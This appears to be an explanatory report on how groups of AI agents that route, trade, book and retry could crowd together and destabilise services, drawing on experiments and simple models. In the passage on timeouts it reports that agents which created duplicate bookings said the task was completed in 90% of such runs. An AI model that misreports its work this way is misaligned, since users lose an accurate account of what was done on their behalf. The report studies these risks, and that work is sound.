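The evidence on whether AI agents crowd together conflicts. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that a gap between an asset's price and its true value would justify, then compared the rest. The more capable two models were, the more similar their remaining trades were. Capability explained roughly half of the variation in similarity between pairs, and whether the same company had built both models made no significant difference. But the 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they are not independent, and the weakest models may have differed from the rest partly because their answers were noisier.

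The minority-game pilot suggests the same pattern. An all-Gemini 3.1 Pro population lost 0.40 points per agent per round, while an all-Flash-Lite population lost 0.26. In the song experiment, however, models with higher benchmark scores followed the crowd less. Models without a reasoning mode moved two to three times as far from their independent choices as reasoning models did. When popular songs came first, GPT-5 came close to the human result.

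This conflict may arise partly because the studies measured different things. Hashemi and colleagues measured how much a model changes its choice after seeing what others chose, while Ross and colleagues measured whether two models respond alike to the same facts. A model could ignore popularity and still pick the same song as its copies. But that difference can't explain the results of Ballestero and colleagues, who measured matching directly. When told to differ from a copy, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini matched it 11% and 14% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 39% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 93%. Capability alone therefore doesn't predict whether copies will crowd together.

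### How far the games resemble real services

In the road game, all agents leave at the same moment, want the same thing and read the same message. Real users have different destinations and departure times, and their agents could check current traffic. These differences should spread choices out, just as load balancers herd less when the age of their data varies. But a real population could be thousands of times larger, and independent differences largely average out at that size, leaving any tendency the agents share.

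Much of this evidence comes from small or older models, and none comes from the strongest models of late 2026. More reasoning had opposite effects on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna, so an operator would have to repeat these group tests with each new version.

### Changing the message, or who receives it

A new broadcast eventually ended the crowding on the two roads. On day 31, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the tip and warning with the previous day's travel times. At first, almost every agent switched to the empty road, which moved the crowding there, and trips took 94 to 100 minutes. By days 36 to 50, the average had fallen to between 67 and 74 minutes, from 92 before the change. The jam therefore depended on the daily message, whereas a metastable failure sustains itself. Because the switch both removed the warning and added travel times, the effect of each is unknown.

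More information did not reliably help. Adding travel times to the broadcast tip raised the average trip from 64 to 80 minutes, and the crowd swung between the roads. When the broadcast also included the warning, adding travel times reduced the average only from 95 to 86 minutes. Of two other wordings of the warning, one left the agents stuck and the other brought the average down to 83 minutes.

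Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all of them. In groups of 20, the rest received travel times:

| Agents warned | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trip | 71 min | 65 min | 69 min | 80 min | 95 min |

About 70% of agents that see travel times take the emptier road, but only 4% of warned agents do. If a share w of the agents receives the warning, the two groups balance when

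0.7(1 − w) + 0.04w = 0.5

which gives a w of about 30%. The right share depends on how the particular model responds, and warning too many is worse than warning none. Even the best result was no shorter than the 64 minutes that the 50-agent populations achieved with the plain tip.

### Private random numbers

Giving each copy its own random number should break the symmetry. In the minority-game pilot, this cut the correlation between Pro agents from 0.24 to 0.01 when there were two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 when there were six, but hardly changed it when there were three. It did not restore their advantage, though with six Pro agents the loss shrank from 0.33 to 0.24. The second figure comes from a single run. Most agents also seem to have made little use of the number. Only 58% of the Pro agents' choices matched the simple rule of choosing A when the number was below one half, compared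 with the 50% expected by chance.

Even agents that used the number properly would need to know how many copies they were competing with. In the model of Chong and colleagues, the stronger agents keep an advantage above the threshold only if they replace more than this share of their choices with coin tosses:

1 − 2e(1 − f) / ((2q − 1)f)

With e = 0.1 and q = 0.8, that is 22% when they make up 30% of players, 67% at 50% and 92% at 80%. Making a fixed share of choices by coin toss moves the threshold but doesn't remove it.

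Models can randomise better if the task forces them to. Ballestero and colleagues had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random. Copies matched 12% of the time, compared with 26% when the same models were trying to differ. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, also reduced matches, but not to the human level, and it made the models worse at tasks where they had to agree. Mori and Johnson propose letting a language model set the probability of a request and leaving the random draw to separate software. They have not tested this, but load balancers already use ordinary code to pick servers at random.

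### Mixing different models

When the task was to name something different, replacing one of two copies with another model cut matches from 27% to 8%. Mixing works less well if the models share the same tendencies. If single agents' errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error of N agents is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first does not. In the trading scenarios, single models had a variance of 0.021, and averaging any number of them could not bring it below 0.010. Choosing models from different companies would not solve this if, as Ross and colleagues found, the company makes little difference.

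Mixing models can make coordination harder. In the number game, mixed groups of two or three models needed 13.8 rounds when they knew the size of the error, more than groups of any single model. The models behaved differently, but not in ways that complemented each other.

Nobody has yet tested a mix of different models on the two roads. Mixing GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash, the three models tested there, would probably not help much, because all three avoided the recommended road after the warning. If each kept its usual response, only about 10% of an evenly mixed population would take the empty road, and the average trip would still take about 86 minutes.

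## How could AI agents that book, dispatch and retry destabilise real services?

The GPT-5.4 mini agents that jammed one of two simulated roads could only choose a route. The personal agents available in late 2026 can also reserve a table, buy the last ticket or resend a failed order. These actions change what is left for other customers, and if other agents react to that change, a feedback loop can form in a real business.

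### What agents already do

Forlini reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that on 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened Dots, its personal agents, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots previously required a $100 plan. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts its user connects. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot can also watch several websites for a suitable apartment, or notice a price drop on a television and request a refund once the user approves. Purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet also need approval (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

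Meta launched its agent, Muse, in September to book, buy and negotiate for users (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer people use it regularly. A few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people prompted it at least once a week, according to internal data cited in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. In October, Meta's chief executive said about 25% of people who had created a Muse used it daily (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*). None of these figures shows how many bookings the agents make or how many requests they send.

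Language models have a much smaller documented role in running services. The known dispatch rules for buses, ride-hailing and load balancing are formulas, matching algorithms or, in Chicago's bus trials, a neural network trained only to hold buses. Researchers have proposed language-model assistants that would help monitor and coordinate electricity grid control rooms under human supervision.

The evidence that such agents could destabilise a service therefore comes from experiments and inference, not from running services.

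| Possible loop | Shown in experiments | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Agents crowd one provider | Agents usually take the first offer | Crowding overloads the provider, and the agents move on together |
| Agents drain a shared reserve | The whole loop, in a simulation | The same would happen to a real reserve |
| Agents multiply requests | Agents duplicate actions after timeouts | Duplicates slow the service and cause more timeouts |
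| Agents that run a service overcorrect | Groups of models overshoot a target in a number game | The same would happen in dispatch or server scaling |

### The first offer usually wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built by Microsoft researchers, in which some agents shopped for customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, asked about prices and amenities, received offers and paid for one.

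Shopping agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when the search returned the three best-matching businesses. With a more realistic search, going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on the list.

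The agents also rarely compared offers. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first offer 60 to 100% of the time and almost never the third. The least biased case was GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, where it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by improving its price or quality.

Software can answer just as quickly when a business is full as when it is empty, so a quick answer is little evidence of spare capacity. When people answer the phone, a busy restaurant answers more slowly and some callers go elsewhere, which eases the load. A restaurant whose software counts its tables will stop making offers when it is full, so crowding does little harm. But a delivery company that accepts every order could fall hours behind while its software keeps winning new ones by answering quickly, much as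 a misconfigured server attracts requests by rejecting them quickly.

This last step is an inference. Bansal and co-workers used a static market, in which neither side learned from earlier results. The models they tested are also at least a year old.

### Customers who switch too fast

Agents that do compare prices could cause a different problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a hypothetical market in which one seller cuts its price slightly and many shopping agents switch to it. The seller responds by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, which does the same.

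Whether this settles down depends on how quickly customers switch. Suppose 1,000 customers choose between two energy retailers. Each retailer raises its price by 1 cent for every 10 customers it has above 500 and lowers it by 1 cent for every 10 below. Retailer A starts with 550 customers, so its price is 10 cents higher than its rival's. The table shows A's customers on each day.

| Customers who switch per cent of price difference | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
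|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 550 | 530 | 518 | 511 | 506 |
| 12 | 550 | 430 | 598 | 363 | 692 |

The swings grow if more than ten customers switch for each cent, or more than five if the agents use the previous day's prices. Many people don't bother to change supplier to save a few cents, and that inertia keeps the gain low. An agent that checks every day and switches without any effort from its user removes that inertia.

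### Four agents and a shared energy store

Some shared resources renew more slowly as they run down. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated four households that shared an energy store. A copy of the same model made the decisions for each household. Every household used 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and had a daytime surplus of 7.25 kWh, so together they were 11 kWh short per round. They could cover the shortfall by drawing from the store or switching off flexible devices.

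Each agent's prompt contained an instruction to maintain its own electricity service for as long as the simulation lasted, and a warning that heavy use of the store could reduce future capacity for everyone. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

The store held up to 60 kWh and started half full. In each round it gained

r × S × (1 − S/60)

where S is the energy in the store and r is the renewal rate. This is highest when the store is half full. In the scarcest of the four main settings, r was 0.611:

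| Energy in the store | Replenished per round | Shortfall against the 11 kWh needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 kWh | 9.2 kWh | 1.8 kWh |
| 15 kWh | 6.9 kWh | 4.1 kWh |
| 5 kWh | 2.8 kWh | 8.2 kWh |

This is positive feedback, because taking too much reduces the next round's supply, which widens the shortfall. Early on, the households could have prevented this and kept the store about half full by using a combined 1.8 kWh less, under 5% of their nightly consumption.

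The next table shows how far the store was below its most productive level, averaged over 24 rounds and ten runs. The columns give the most energy the store could regain per round.

| Model | 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 9.2 kWh | 9.2 kWh, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 13% | 39% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.5% | 24% | 46% | 10% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 36% | 58% | 58% |

In the scarcest setting, the store ran practically empty in 29 of the 30 runs with low reasoning effort. Households then had to buy energy from the grid, and they bought more than 90% of it in the second half of the simulation, so the agents mostly harmed their own later service. More reasoning helped Gemini a great deal, but the small changes for GPT and Grok could be due to chance.

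Selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how the store would be used by a planner acting for all four households, and by households that cared only about themselves. The planner never let the store fall below its most productive level. The selfish households didn't either if they valued service in the next round at 95% of service now, but at 90% they drained the store about as badly as the models did. The models therefore behaved as if they were impatient, though poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the store renews itself could produce the same behaviour.

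Many digital resources lack this loop. Reid and colleagues describe agents that share a daily allowance of calls to an online service and use it up early, which stalls everyone's work. But the full allowance returns the next day, however quickly they used it. The shortage could still reinforce itself if agents rushed to make calls before the others used up the allowance.

### When a timeout leads to a second booking

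If an agent's booking request times out, the booking may have failed, gone through without a confirmation, or still be in progress. A retry can therefore create a second booking. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same on every attempt so that the service carries out the request only once.

An agent can also check whether the first attempt worked before trying again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that this reduced duplicates in a simulator with two kinds of task. But if the first request is still in progress, the check finds nothing, and leading models created a duplicate in 56% of runs, according to *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026).

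When every service accepted idempotency keys, agents attached them in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so the user might not know there was an extra booking to cancel.

Small changes in wording can affect whether agents use the keys correctly. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other versions of GPT-5.6 made no mistakes on this test.

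These results suggest a loop in which a busy service responds slowly, agents give up on more requests that are still in progress and send them again, and the duplicates slow the service further. If each timeout has a 56% chance of producing one duplicate, duplicates add about 1% to demand when 2% of bookings time out, and 28% when half do. A duplicate web search wastes only a fraction of a second of computing, but a duplicate restaurant booking can block a table all evening. The experiments did not test this loop, because their duplicates did not slow the service down.

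### Twenty-seven calls for one booking

Retries multiply when each program in a chain retries its own failed requests. Suppose a user's agent tries a booking up to three times. For each attempt, a travel website calls the airline's booking service up to three times, and for each of those calls, the service tries its database up to three times. If the database never responds, one booking leads to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 database calls.

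If a share p of database calls fails at random, the average number of calls per booking is

(1 − p²⁷) / (1 − p)

| Database calls that fail | 10% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per booking | 1.1 | 2 | 4 | 9.4 | 27 |

Under Huang and colleagues' recovery condition, this database is certain to recover from any overload only if its normal load is below 1/27 (about 4%) of capacity. The threshold would be 33% if only the agent retried.

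Agents also depend on the companies that run their models. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes a retry storm in which many agents lose their usual model provider at once and retry at the same fixed interval. It reports cascading connection errors in stress tests, and includes a simulation of 100 agents switching to a backup that accepts 15 requests a minute. Even if the requests were perfectly spaced, the backup would need almost seven minutes to accept one from each agent. If each agent retried every second until it succeeded, the backup would receive about 5,000 requests in the first minute.

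### Constant checking and spare bookings

An agent that watches for apartments or lower prices has to keep checking. If a million people each check a listings site twice a day, the site receives about 23 requests a second, but if each has an agent that checks every ten minutes, it receives about 1,700. The extra checking uses up the site's spare capacity, though it doesn't increase by itself. It becomes a self-reinforcing loop if agents check more often when listings are scarce or pages fail to load.

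Agents could also make several bookings and cancel all but one. If a town has 100 restaurant tables and 70 parties each need one, agents that try to hold two tables per party would try to book 140. Every restaurant would appear full, though 30 tables would be empty that evening. An agent that finds everything full has a reason to book earlier next time and hold more spares, which makes tables look even scarcer. In ride-hailing, spare bookings could push the market towards a "wild goose chase", in which drivers spend much of their time travelling to distant pickups.

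People already make spare bookings, but each one takes effort. An agent can make them for thousands of users with almost no human effort, though it could also cancel more promptly than people do. The effect of either behaviour on services is an inference.

### Agents in the control room

A language model that takes seconds to answer is too slow to assign each request on a busy website. It could more plausibly be used to decide how many servers to run, when to add buses or what price to charge. These decisions take time to have an effect, so the model could overcorrect.

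Suppose an agent checks a website every five minutes, and new servers take seven minutes to start. At the first check the website is overloaded, so the agent orders ten more servers. At the second check those servers are still starting and the website is still overloaded, so the agent orders another ten unless it accounts for its first order. A simple scaling program can make the same mistake.

The best available evidence on how strongly models correct errors comes from the number game of Maini and colleagues, in which groups of models corrected 139% of each error and groups of people corrected 77%. A controller that corrected 139% would settle with fresh information but not with information one step old, while one that corrected 77% would settle in both cases. The comparison is loose because the models overshot partly from acting without information about which others would adjust. A single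 agent in charge of all the servers would not have that problem, but several agents managing different parts of one service might.

### Cycles, chaos and sudden shifts

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats a group of agents as a dynamical system, a set of equations for how things change over time. The agents' actions and surroundings change, and if the agents learn, their strategies change too, so each agent is adapting to others that are also adapting. A learning rule that reliably finds the best strategy for a single agent can then cycle between strategies.

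Two other kinds of instability, chaos and phase transitions, would be harder to foresee. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. In theoretical studies, chaos can become normal as the number of learning agents grows, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reported that no cases were known in the leading AI systems of its time. In a phase transition, a small change, such as the arrival of a few new agents, abruptly alters how the whole system behaves.

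A model update could be such a change. According to Forlini, OpenAI began sending some of the Dots' tasks to cheaper models in November. An update like this can alter the behaviour of many agents at once, even if their users change nothing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that regulators might need to control when models update, or limit how many agents interact, in the most important systems.

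The closest real precedent is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US stocks lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. It involved trading algorithms, not language models. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that many experts blamed the algorithms, while *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites more recent studies concluding that they worsened the crash but did not cause it. An automatic pause in trading stopped the cycle. Most other research on these instabilities uses small, abstract games and simple learning programs.

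### Reasons for less alarm

In many of the experiments, agents lack options they would have in real markets. Those in the energy simulation could not talk to each other, and those on the two roads could not reserve space. An agent with a confirmed booking doesn't need to guess what everyone else will do. If a restaurant is full, it refuses the request and the agent tries another, so many identical agents can fill the first restaurant without overloading it.

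Agents can also follow limits and respond to prices more consistently than people. They nearly always used idempotency keys when services accepted them. Raising prices before a service fills up could spread out agents' demand if they don't all react too strongly. Human approval slows agents down and makes their purchases less likely to arrive together, because people answer at different times, though a price may change before the user approves the purchase. Approval is less reliable when an agent runs a whole service, because the staff could fall behind, as Waymo's did during the blackout.

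These safeguards work only if most agents observe them. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint fails because agents that hold back lose out to those that don't, so the limits have to be part of the shared system. Payment companies have built one part of such a system. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant, its bank and the card issuer recognise purchases made by agents. But a shop that identifies agents only when they pay can't use that information to limit the searches, checks and retries that come before.
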